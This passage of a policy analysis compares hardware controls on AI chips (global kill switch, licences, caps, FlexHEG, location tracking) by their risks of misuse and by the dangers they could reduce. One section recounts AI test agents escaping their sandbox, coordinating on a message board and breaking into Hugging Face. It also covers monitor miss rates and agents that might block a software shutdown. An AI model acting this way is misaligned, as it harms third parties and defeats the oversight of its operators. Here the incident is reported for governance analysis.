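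How soon such a law could work depends on whom it has to stop. Ansari rates licence checks that use existing security features as feasible in the near term, but says checks that could withstand a government need research. The weaker version might be enough to make smuggling unprofitable, but it would be a poor basis for a global off switch. Ansari advises lawmakers to fund the research before they require mechanisms that don't yet exist, and to start sooner on common standards for chip registries.

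### The designs side by side

The readiness ratings in this table are Ansari's unless the table gives another basis. They describe the technology, so they don't include the time new chips would take to replace old ones.

| Design | What engineers have to provide | Readiness | What inspectors have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global switch | A lock in every new chip, a secure clock and shared signing keys | Lock needs research; shared control is speculative | The number of chips, and a sample of their locks and keys |
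| Individual licences | A lock, a tamper-resistant meter and an office to issue licences | Near-term against weak attackers; needs research against governments | Locks and meters, and who holds each chip |
| Cluster cap inside the chip | Chips that recognise approved partners and slow other links | Speculative | Pods, replacement chips and hidden connections |
| Speed cap outside the chip | Slower network equipment | Near-term | Cables and network equipment, for as long as the cap lasts |
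| Usage reporting | Counters that the owner can't reset, or outside meters | On-chip counters need research; coarse power monitoring is deployable | Continuing totals, compared with declared work |
| Workload attestation | Protected keys and records in the chip | Needs research | Continuing records, with some of the work repeated |
| Off-chip verification | Taps, sensors and trusted computers | Varies: inspection is deployable, but nobody has built Cankaya's full system | Continuing traffic and power use, and the building itself |
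| FlexHEG | A guarantee processor, a sealed enclosure and secure updates | Needs research | Enclosures, firmware and current rules |
| Graduated slowdown | Adjustable controls on data flow inside the chip | Not rated; tested only in simulation | Whether the controls are present and respond to orders |
| Monitored sites | Secure buildings and monitoring equipment | Inspection is deployable | Chips that never arrived, and continuing use of those that did |
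| Location tracking | Signed replies and servers at known places | Near-term in software | Each chip's replies, and any chip that stops replying |

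## Who could misuse each design

Anyone who can withhold permission from a chip can do so for a bad reason. A regulator might punish a company it dislikes, a signatory might demand a favour, and a government might exempt its own armed forces from the rules. Someone who stole the signing keys could cause different problems. An owner's exposure to each of these risks depends largely on whether one permission covers one chip or all of them.

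### Cutting off one company, country or critic

Under individual licences, a regulator can stop a company by not answering its next request. If a cloud company's licences last 11.5 days at full speed, each of its chips needs about 32 renewals a year. The regulator could delay any of them by a week, citing a paperwork review, without accusing the company of anything.

Most critics of a government, such as newspapers and campaign groups, rent computing time or use somebody else's model rather than owning AI chips. The regulator could still cut off their access by hinting to the cloud company that its chip authorizations would be renewed more easily if it dropped them as customers.

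Governments can already apply this kind of pressure without a lock on the chip. According to Astral Codex Ten, the US government banned Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable because it feared people would use the model for hacking and terrorism. It lifted the ban after Anthropic promised extra safeguards.

It can also be hard to prove that a supplier has restricted a service. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) mentions a dispute over Starshield, a SpaceX satellite network that Ukraine uses. President Zelenskyy says curbs on the network are hampering Ukraine's drone defences, but SpaceX denies slowing it.

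Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* applies the argument to whole countries. If the United States could track American AI chips and disable them remotely, it would gain enormous power over everyone who had bought them. Kellerman compares this with the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. Washington could withhold the maintenance, software updates and intelligence the jet depends on, although the rumoured kill switch does not exist. Europe could not quickly switch to its own chips. The European Union wants to raise its share of world chip manufacturing from 10% to 20% by 2030, but Kellerman cites estimates that it will reach only 11.7%.

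A cap on cluster size gives a regulator less leverage if the manufacturer fixes it permanently, because the owner never needs further permission. An adjustable cap restores that leverage, since the regulator could raise it for one laboratory and not for its competitor.

The global switch does much better on this test. The signature isn't specific to any chip, so it can't be used to exclude the cloud company, and a government would find it hard to keep a short public message from reaching one data centre. The government could still cut off the building's electricity or ban exports to the owner, but it can already do that without the switch.

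### Threatening to stop everyone

A signatory that can't withhold authorization from a single country could still put pressure on one government by withholding it from the whole world. For example, if one of Buterin's three bodies wanted a government to lift its sanctions on a member state, it could announce that it wouldn't sign next Monday's message. Every chip owner in the world would then have a reason to press that government to give in.

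A threat to stop all AI chips would be public and would hurt the signatory's own supporters, so it would probably be rare. A licensing office can make small demands in private every week. Granular licences therefore seem more open to routine extortion, while the global switch seems more open to occasional demands with far more at stake.

A worldwide stop would also affect countries unevenly, and some might gain computing power relative to the rest. Suppose a country has 10 of the world's 100 units of computing power, half of it in unlocked chips, and the rest of the world has 90 units, 5% of it unlocked. A pause would leave the country with 5 units and everyone else with 4.5. World computing power would fall by 90.5%, within Buterin's target, while the country's share would rise from 10% to 53%. If that country had influence over one signatory, it would have a strong motive to cause a pause.

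In the early years, the main beneficiaries would probably be American, because five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, all of it in unlocked chips. Later, countries with their own chip factories or many smuggled chips might gain the advantage.

Kellerman cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Those chips would have provided about 10% of the country's training capacity, or 40% on the highest estimates. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and other documents. The documents covered projects worth about $3.2 billion, many of which relied on restricted Nvidia chips. Some projects were only planned, so that figure doesn't show how many chips had arrived.

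### How many signatories should have to agree

Even very reliable bodies would sometimes misuse the veto that a three-of-three rule gives them. Suppose each body independently refuses to sign without good reason in 0.1% of weeks, or about once in 19 years. With three bodies signing weekly, the chips need 156 signatures a year. The chance that all of them arrive is 0.999^156, or about 86%, so the chance of at least one wrongful stop is about 14% in a year and 79% over ten years.

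If any two signatures were enough, a wrongful stop would require two bodies to refuse in the same week. There are three possible pairs, so the weekly chance is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. Over a year that comes to about 0.02%.

However, two bodies could then override a third that had good reason to stop. To estimate how much this weakens the safeguard, suppose that in a real emergency each body has a 70% chance of recognising the danger and refusing to sign.

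| Signatures needed to keep chips running | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance of a stop in a real emergency | Keys a thief would need to end a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 14% | 97% | Three |
| Two of three | 0.02% | 78% | Two |
| One of three | 0.000005% | 34% | One |

The very small numbers assume that the bodies fail independently. But a cyberattack could hit two of them at once, or two could belong to the same diplomatic bloc. If a shared cause made two bodies refuse together in 0.01% of weeks, the yearly chance of a wrongful stop under the two-of-three rule would rise from 0.02% to about 0.5%.

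Another remedy would keep all three signatures and still require a new message every week, but make each message last two weeks, so one missed message wouldn't stop the chips. If a missed week didn't make another more likely, the yearly chance of a wrongful stop would fall from 14% to about 0.05%. This would protect against power cuts and clerical errors, but a body that wanted concessions could still refuse to sign two weeks in a row. Stopping the chips in an emergency would also take a week longer.

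### Stealing the keys

In a licence scheme, a thief with a stolen key can grant permission but not revoke it. To turn off the world's chips, a hacker would have to stop the signatories from signing. Under the three-of-three rule, which requires all three bodies to sign, the hacker could do this by disabling one body's signing equipment until the current message expired.

A thief would need all three keys to restart the chips during a global pause. With Buterin's optional blockchain safeguard, the thief would also have to publish the signatures, so everyone else's chips would restart too. A stolen key for individual licences would be more profitable, because the thief could quietly sell licences to smugglers for years, unless the issuer had divided the key among several parties.

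FlexHEG, the design with rules that several governments can update, could do the most damage if misused. Someone who stole enough keys could approve new firmware that might stop the chips or send out copies of the models on them.

### Reading other people's work

The global switch collects almost nothing about anyone's work, because its chips only receive messages. Individual licences disclose more than their designers may intend. If a company that usually renews every 29 days starts renewing every 12, it is probably using its chips much more heavily. An official could pass this information to a competitor or use it to trade the company's shares. Usage reporting provides the same information directly, and workload attestation can add evidence about the models.

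Location tracking falls in between. The security specialists cited by TRT World thought companies could build it without exposing customers' confidential data. But a list of where every company keeps its chips would interest spies and military planners. Kellerman points out that the US government wouldn't need to keep one, because it could order exporters to hand over their records.

### Exempting the armed forces

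Buterin considers armed forces the most likely cause of a catastrophe involving superintelligent AI. He also expects governments to exempt armed forces, and companies that work closely with them, from safety laws by default. If he is right, an AI company could avoid a pause by signing a defence contract.

With individual licences, a government could exempt its military chips by secretly renewing the licence for each one. With a global switch, it would need chips without the lock or with different keys. Making those takes a special production run, which leaves records and involves many people, so inspectors would be more likely to find out.

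But an exemption from a global switch is also worth more. A force with 100,000 H100s would have had only 0.5% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. After a 99% cut that spared its chips, it would have had half of what was left.

### Rules that grow after the sale

US chip controls have expanded several times recently. When Nvidia was preparing its location software in late 2025, TRT World described it as an optional update for customers. A year later, Nvidia made it compulsory for some overseas cloud providers.

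American controls have also spread from owning chips to renting them. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop restricted countries from using advanced chips remotely through data centres elsewhere. The rule also required licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, The Standard reported in *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

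Reuters reported that Foster first wanted regulators both to track exported chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act kept only the tracking, and he now hopes to add operating licences in a separate bill. Meanwhile, the government loosened its export rules in January 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the government now decides case by case whether to allow exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, instead of presuming it will refuse them. A foreign buyer therefore can't count on the present rules lasting.

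These changes governed sales and services. Updatable hardware would let regulators apply similar changes to chips that customers had already bought. A global switch with permanent keys and a fixed message format is harder to extend, but its lock lasts as long as the chip, so someone who bought an old server chip for home use in 2035 might still need weekly permission to run it.

### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

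On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control.

China Daily (2025) reported the regulator's reasons. Some American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and the regulator said American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. Neither proves that the H20 contained a backdoor. But a government could worry without proof about a chip designed in a rival country whose lawmakers openly want to control it, especially when a hidden circuit would be hard to find.

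Nvidia went further that August and rejected such controls altogether in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a kill switch would create a single point of failure and be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. It argued that features such as remotely wiping a lost phone were different because they were optional and the user controlled them.

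Its historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it. The comparison applies most closely to FlexHEG, whose guarantee processor can see almost everything the AI chip does. It applies less closely to a simple licence lock, which holds only a public key and gives nobody access to the owner's data.

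Nvidia's point about a single failure is harder to answer. The company noted in its post that its processors are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. The proposals for AI chips wouldn't cover most of that equipment, but hospitals and airports also use data centres, and a mistaken global stop would affect all of those data centres at once. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose anything that deters foreign buyers, but that doesn't make its engineering objection wrong.

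### Is chip control a surveillance state?

Critics of Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, made the broader complaint that tracking all AI chips would create an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped write the plan, replied in July 2026 that its rules resembled ordinary industrial regulation.

Alexander's main comparison was with controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register, accept inspections and guard their stock, and pharmacies record each sale in a database. These rules cause paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply still costs about $14, and most people never notice the system. He guessed that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden and raise chip prices by a few percent.

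Enforcing controls on AI chips need not become oppressive. Bans on cocaine led to police raids and street searches because huge numbers of people could hide the drug. AI chips come from a few factories, cost around $40,000 each and mostly sit in large buildings, so inspectors could deal with companies and leave the public alone. But if people can smuggle 140,000 chips in a year, officials will want to search more widely.

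Alexander added that much of what people feared already existed. The Trump administration had imposed several similar requirements in January 2026, including identity checks on chip buyers' customers. He acknowledged that these were part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. They therefore apply only to a particular kind of export, whereas Plan A would regulate every AI data centre in the participating countries. He also described how OpenAI employees had read a user's disturbing conversations and debated whether to call the police, months before that user killed eight people in Canada. Plan A would forbid consumer AI services from retaining such data.

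Plan A would eventually let either government halt the chips at any time, a power no medicine regulator has over pills that somebody has already bought. The comparison with medicine regulation therefore covers Plan A's registration and inspection rules but leaves out its most powerful feature.

Commenters on Astral Codex Ten worried more about how much hardware the rules would eventually cover. One had built a home computer from cheap old server parts and didn't want locks on such hardware. Another predicted that chipmakers would design products just below any legal threshold, developers would train AI on them, and regulators would respond by covering almost every computer. The prediction about chipmakers is realistic, since Nvidia's A800 stayed just under the 2022 export limit.

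Others replied that AI chips differ enough from gaming processors for regulators to leave a wide margin. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Still, the plan accepts that if consumer production were on course to double, governments might have to cap it or require chips that can't train AI. Alexander expected this only in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, but the commenters' fear does have some basis in the plan.

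He also conceded that a less idealistic government could adopt only the parts of Plan A that concentrate power. It might ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without making companies publish their research in exchange. This seems a stronger objection to the plan than the charge of mass surveillance, because a government could adopt the plan selectively without breaking any lock or reading any conversation.

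### Safeguards and what they cost

Most of these objections have a partial answer, but the answers often make the controls slower or less precise.

| Objection | Possible safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator could starve one company of licences | Automatic renewal unless a court approves a refusal | A slower response to a real violation |
| One signatory could blackmail the world | A two-of-three rule, or a permanent right to run small jobs | A lone body can't stop a real danger, or a pause leaves more chips running |
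| Officials could read private work | Locks that only receive messages, or checks that report only a yes or a no | Less information about dangerous uses |
| A rival could hide a command in the chip | Published designs, joint audits and taps that each country builds itself | Years of work, with no guarantee of finding every flaw |
| Armed forces could exempt themselves | Foreign inspection of chip factories and military data centres | Disclosure of military secrets, which governments may refuse |
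| Rules could spread to new uses and devices | Fixed message formats, and a vote in parliament for any extension | Loopholes that take longer to close |

Nvidia complains that owners would lose control of their chips. No technical change can fix this, because a lock that the owner could switch off wouldn't enforce anything. Owners would need some way to challenge the people who held the keys. In the United States, the Commerce Department can now change chip export rules without Congress, and the proposed AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing those changes. Buterin's essay doesn't describe a court or parliament that could overrule the three international bodies he proposes, so a hospital that lost its computing power in a mistaken pause would have nowhere obvious to appeal.

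## Which dangers each design could reduce

Power over the world's AI chips is worth creating only if it could prevent something worse than its own misuse. Six dangers make a reasonable test of each design. The assessments below apply once most chips contain the necessary hardware, which would take years. As in the earlier examples, a global switch could take up to a week to take effect, and an individual licence of 10^21 operations would last 11.5 days at full speed or 29 days at 40%.

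### AI research that speeds itself up

Suppose one developer's AI systems take over most of the work of designing their successors, and progress that used to take a year starts to take a month. The work would consist of AI agents writing code, thousands of small experiments and an occasional large training run.

A global switch would interrupt all of this at every covered site. The signatories wouldn't need to know which developer was responsible or how close its competitors were. But in the week before the last permission expired, the developer could make as much progress as it used to make in nearly three months.

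A limit on large training runs wouldn't cover agents or most experiments. A graduated slowdown could start within a second and affect only one developer's chips, but somebody would first have to notice that the developer was accelerating. Usage totals probably wouldn't reveal this, because a leading developer keeps its chips busy anyway.

Even a deep cut in compute might slow research less than its size suggests. In the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, ten times as much compute for experiments raises research effort about 2.5 times, an assumption based partly on interviews and surveys. If the ratio also held in reverse, a 90% cut would leave 40% of the research effort and a 99% cut would leave 16%. The loss would probably be larger here, because the researchers would themselves be AI systems that need chips to run.

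### One developer's forbidden training run

Granular limits have a clear advantage when one company breaks the rules with a training run. A global switch would stop the run, but it would also shut down the AI chips used by every hospital and by every competitor that had obeyed the rules. The company would know that the signatories were very unlikely to do that just to punish it.

How well the finer limits work depends on the size of the forbidden training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, a little above the ban's threshold. At 40% utilization, 1,000 H100-class chips could reach that threshold in 29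 days.

A licence of 10^21 operations per chip would cover that entire run, so the regulator would have no chance to refuse a renewal. With licences a tenth of the size, it would have nine chances, one about every three days. Smaller runs also take more inspections to catch. By Shavit's arithmetic, catching a year-long run of 10^25 operations by an owner of 100,000 chips takes about 770 inspections. Catching one of 10^24 would take about ten times as many.

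In theory, FlexHEG would do best, because it would block the run when it reached the limit, without waiting for a regulator to suspect anything. A developer could still try to split the work among clusters joined by slow links, or get more capability out of a run that stayed just under the limit.

### Harmful use of a finished model

A small group that wants help with a biological weapon needs only a capable, already trained model and a few chips, perhaps just one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year.

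A global switch would cut the group off from data centres but not from a graphics card at home. Caps on cluster size and link speed would not hinder the group. A regulator who required attestation could keep a known dangerous model off data-centre chips, but couldn't detect misuse of an approved one.

If the group is using a company's online service, the company can close the account. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft division that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account. This method is much more selective than a chip could be, but it works only while the model stays on machines the company controls.

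A pause could still help indirectly by preventing developers from training a more dangerous model that somebody might later release or steal, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### An AI agent that ignores its limits

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could attack software. One test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a program and retrieve a hidden answer. Agents that got stuck looked for solutions on the internet, which they weren't supposed to reach, and then on other companies' servers.

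OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet through Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages. An OpenAI team notices some of this, and sees an agent using an improvised message board |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashes Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilds it and restarts the tests, and the agents get back online |
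| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a presentation OpenAI gave at a security conference. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked it whether OpenAI had been affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them, and realised that the attack had come from OpenAI itself.

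OpenAI began stopping the agents eight days after they entered Hugging Face and nearly eight weeks after the first signs in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled the July crash didn't know about the message board. The outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, couldn't test that account because OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

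OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, since they were running inside its own tests, but it didn't know it needed to. A chip-level stop would therefore have added almost nothing. Suppose three international bodies had to sign a permission every Monday for AI chips to keep running. The break-in began on Saturday 11 July, and the agents went from a foothold on one machine to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Even if the three bodies had heard about it immediately, the chips would have run until Monday. The bodies would then have had to decide whether to stop the world's AI because of one company's test.

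Better monitoring might have helped more. OpenAI checks many models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't doing so in these tests. It believes its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That comparison favors the monitor, because OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the incident. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

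Monitors also miss attacks. Axios reported that when Anthropic tested its own system, the monitor missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

A guarantee processor could in principle block a powerful model from running without approved safeguards, and such a rule might have made a difference. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses with the public version of ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. But developers deliberately weaken safeguards in such tests to find out what a model can do, so they would probably ask for an exemption.

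The case for a chip-level stop is stronger if the developer has lost control. By 19 July the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. More capable agents in that position might block a shutdown command sent through software, but they couldn't change a chip's circuits. If the agents had copied their model to rented chips in several countries, OpenAI couldn't have ended the attack alone. A global switch would have reached every covered chip without anyone having to find the copies, though it would have missed any on older chips.

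Afterwards OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller experiments continued so that staff could check the new safeguards. A company evidently doesn't need special hardware to stop its own training, and it can choose what to stop more precisely than a global switch could. But its competitors were free to continue, and they had only OpenAI's word that the runs had stopped. Power monitoring or workload attestation could have given them proof.

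### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. If anyone could link that many chips, they could perform 10^26 operations in under five days at 40% utilization.

A global switch would do nothing about smuggling in normal times, because the weekly message that keeps a hospital's chips running would also keep smuggled ones running. Smuggled chips with the lock would stop only when all other locked chips did.

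Individual licences would work much better against this danger, because a missing chip would stop working within days or weeks wherever it was. Location tracking would help show which chips had gone missing. In one case that Epoch AI lists, journalists reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted equipment equal to about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the rest went to China. Under a licence scheme, Megaspeed would have had to account for the missing processors or let them stop working.

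A smuggler's front company could apply for licences. Epoch AI guesses that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggled chips, though the figure could be from 10% to 80%. Licences would make each discovery more useful, since a detected chip would stop working even if it had already crossed the border. They wouldn't affect the chips smuggled so far, which have no locks.

A cluster cap could make small shipments less valuable because a buyer might struggle to combine them. One seller in China described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips. None of these mechanisms would stop a Chinese company from renting chips abroad. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its estimate because US rules generally allowed them at the time.

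### A hidden state project

A government with its own chip factories could make chips without locks, install them in a secret building and keep its scientists quiet. Neither a global switch nor a licence would stop those chips. Network taps and power meters wouldn't help until somebody found the building.

One of Plan A's authors gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. In the plan's scenario, a hidden project of this kind has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s in 2029, out of about 200 million worldwide. Roughly half of the world's total goes to AI research, so the open projects have about 200 times as much compute as the hidden project, which needs more than a decade to reach superintelligence.

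A global stop would increase a hidden project's share of the AI chips still running. After a 99% cut, 2 million H100 equivalents would remain in operation, and the hidden project would have a quarter of them. A government would therefore gain more by staying outside the system as the switch shut down more of everyone else's chips.

Detection would have to come from production records, intelligence agencies and staff willing to talk, and might take years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty relies on similar methods to find chips. To stop them, it relies on sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting the project.

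### How much time a pause would buy

The AI Futures Project has published a partial answer for a different policy, in which developers keep all their chips but their compute stops growing. One of its modellers ran the AI Futures Model with Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions and no further growth in compute for experiments or training.

| Growth in compute stops | AI can take over a developer's coding | Further time until superintelligence |
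|---|---|---|
| Never | Early 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

In the model, stopping compute growth in 2027 delays automated coding by about nine years, while stopping it in 2029 delays it by only one. By 2029 developers would have accumulated two more years of chips, and compute for experiments was growing about threefold a year. A halt also slows research only gradually, because developers keep the chips they have and lose only those they would have received later. In 2029, automated coding is projected to be only about 14 months away, which leaves little time for that loss to matter.

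In the modeller's simplified calculation, about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from compute and the rest from people. A halt therefore eventually cuts the growth of software progress to about 30% of what it would have been. These results came from an unreleased version of the model, and other assumptions would change them.

Nobody in the project modelled Buterin's proposal of a sudden 90–99% cut lasting one or two years; the modelled halts are permanent. If a 90% cut left 40% of the research effort, a two-year pause would allow 0.8 years of ordinary progress, a delay of 1.2 years. A 99% cut would cause a delay of about 1.7 years. These figures are very rough, but a two-year pause can't delay progress by much more than two years. If factories kept making chips during the pause, developers would restart with the hardware they would have had anyway, and only their methods would be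 behind.

A pause would gain less time if some countries ignored it. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, others would probably catch up in a couple of years.

How people use a slowdown may matter more than how long it lasts. One of Plan A's authors put the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carried out the plan well for ten years, 50% if they only imposed harsh compute caps for the same period, and 20% with no slowdown. These are personal guesses about the author's own plan, but the gap between the first two figures has a plausible basis, since crude caps would also hold back AI safety research, much of which requires studying powerful models. A global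 switch would be worse in this respect because its signatories can't exempt anyone, including safety laboratories.

### When a pause breaks down

Forethought's "dry tinder" objection, introduced with Plan A, is that a growing stock of chips makes the end of an agreement more dangerous. By the plan's estimates, an intelligence explosion in 2040 would be about 600 times faster than one before the agreement.

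Forethought adds that software would accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies would publish new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could immediately start using all the forbidden ones. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion, and each would have reason to fear that another might start one first.

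The objection also applies to a global switch, since chips would sit idle during a pause, ready to restart. If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about six times as large after two years. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. If that is right, an explosion that would have taken a year before the pause would take a little over three months after it. A ban on large training runs has a similar weakness if data centres can keep adding chips for inference, because owners could use many of the same chips for training once the ban collapsed.

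How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI development would have been without a deal. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction were only 10%, the extra chips could create a new danger.

Forethought leans towards limiting the number of chips first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, but would find it very hard to destroy chips their economies had come to depend on.

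Plan A accepts that the danger is real, and its scheme of mutual destruction is largely meant to address it. It still prefers adding chips, because new algorithms would leak to hidden projects, while data centres are easier for a government to guard. Extra compute would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in readable text. One author nevertheless sees about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, and considers this a bigger risk than a hidden project overtaking the others, which the author puts at around 20%.

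The two sides are closer than they sound here. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests working out a version of the plan that would mainly limit compute instead of algorithms, and notes that this version would be easier to enforce.

The speed-up of 600 times is probably too high. A commenter on Forethought's post pointed out that some steps take a fixed time. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, more chips won't produce it in an hour. But the objection still holds if the speed-up is only five times. That would turn a year into about ten weeks, which is very little time for governments to negotiate a new agreement.

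### Why the limits wear out

A cap on training compute stays the same while developers learn to do more with each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about five each year, with a 95% range of two to ten, using Meta's first LLaMA models for comparison. Using Llama 2, the estimate is a factor of four, with a range of one to ten, which includes the possibility of no improvement.

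Other estimates are far higher. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls after someone first reaches it, which is the relevant measure for a developer trying to reproduce a banned model. Part of the apparent saving may not be real, because newer models do more of their computation during inference, which a count of training operations leaves out.

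These rates imply very different lifetimes for a cap of 10^24 operations.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10^24 operations can do what 10^26 can do now |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 |
| 5 times | 2.9 |
| 10 times | 2.0 |
| 60 times | 1.1 |

A strict cap might slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. These were the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If the total gain was 10,000-fold, everything else would have contributed only about threefold. Developers confined to small runs might therefore benefit much less from new methods than the table suggests. This result relies on extrapolation, however,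 and the next important discovery might not follow the same pattern.

The draft treaty would let its members lower the thresholds as methods improved and would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. The research ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a researcher can test many ideas on a small machine.

A global switch doesn't depend on a threshold that can go out of date, but any chips it fails to stop become more useful each year. A 99% cut to the stock in operation at the end of 2025 would have left 160,000 H100 equivalents running. If efficiency still improved fivefold a year, after two years those chips could do what 4 million could at the start, a quarter of the original stock. This is close to a worst case, because a pause would slow efficiency improvements by preventing researchers from running experiments.

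Consumer hardware catches up too, as Buterin concedes. Epoch AI puts its lag behind the best models at a year or less. If that continued, by the end of a two-year pause a home computer could match the best models available at its start. The lag would probably grow, because someone would still have to train the smaller models that make this possible, mostly on data-centre chips. Even so, anyone planning to rely on a pause would need to use it quickly.

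The table assumes working locks and someone who knows when to act.

| Danger | What a global switch would do | Most useful alternative | How fast | What would get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research that speeds itself up | Stop it or slow it greatly at all covered sites | Slowing one developer's chips | Switch: up to a week. Slowdown: under a second after an order | Research on unlocked chips, and progress made before anyone noticed |
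| A forbidden training run | Stop it, along with everyone else's work | FlexHEG's count of operations, or small individual licences | FlexHEG: at the limit. Licences: days or weeks | Runs under the limit that use better methods |
| Harmful use of a finished model | Stop it in data centres | Closing accounts, and lists of approved models | Accounts: as soon as the company acts. Switch: up to a week | Models on home computers, and misuse of approved models |
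| An agent that ignores its limits | Help if the developer has lost control | The developer's own monitoring and shutdown | Shutdown: 30 minutes after a severe alert, under OpenAI's rule. Switch: up to a week | Anything the monitor misses, and copies on unlocked chips |
| Smuggled chips | Nothing until a worldwide pause | Individual licences | When the current licence runs out | Unlocked chips, and front companies with valid licences |
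| A hidden state project | Stop only its locked chips | Chip registries, intelligence and whistleblowers | Possibly years to find it | Chips from factories outside the scheme |
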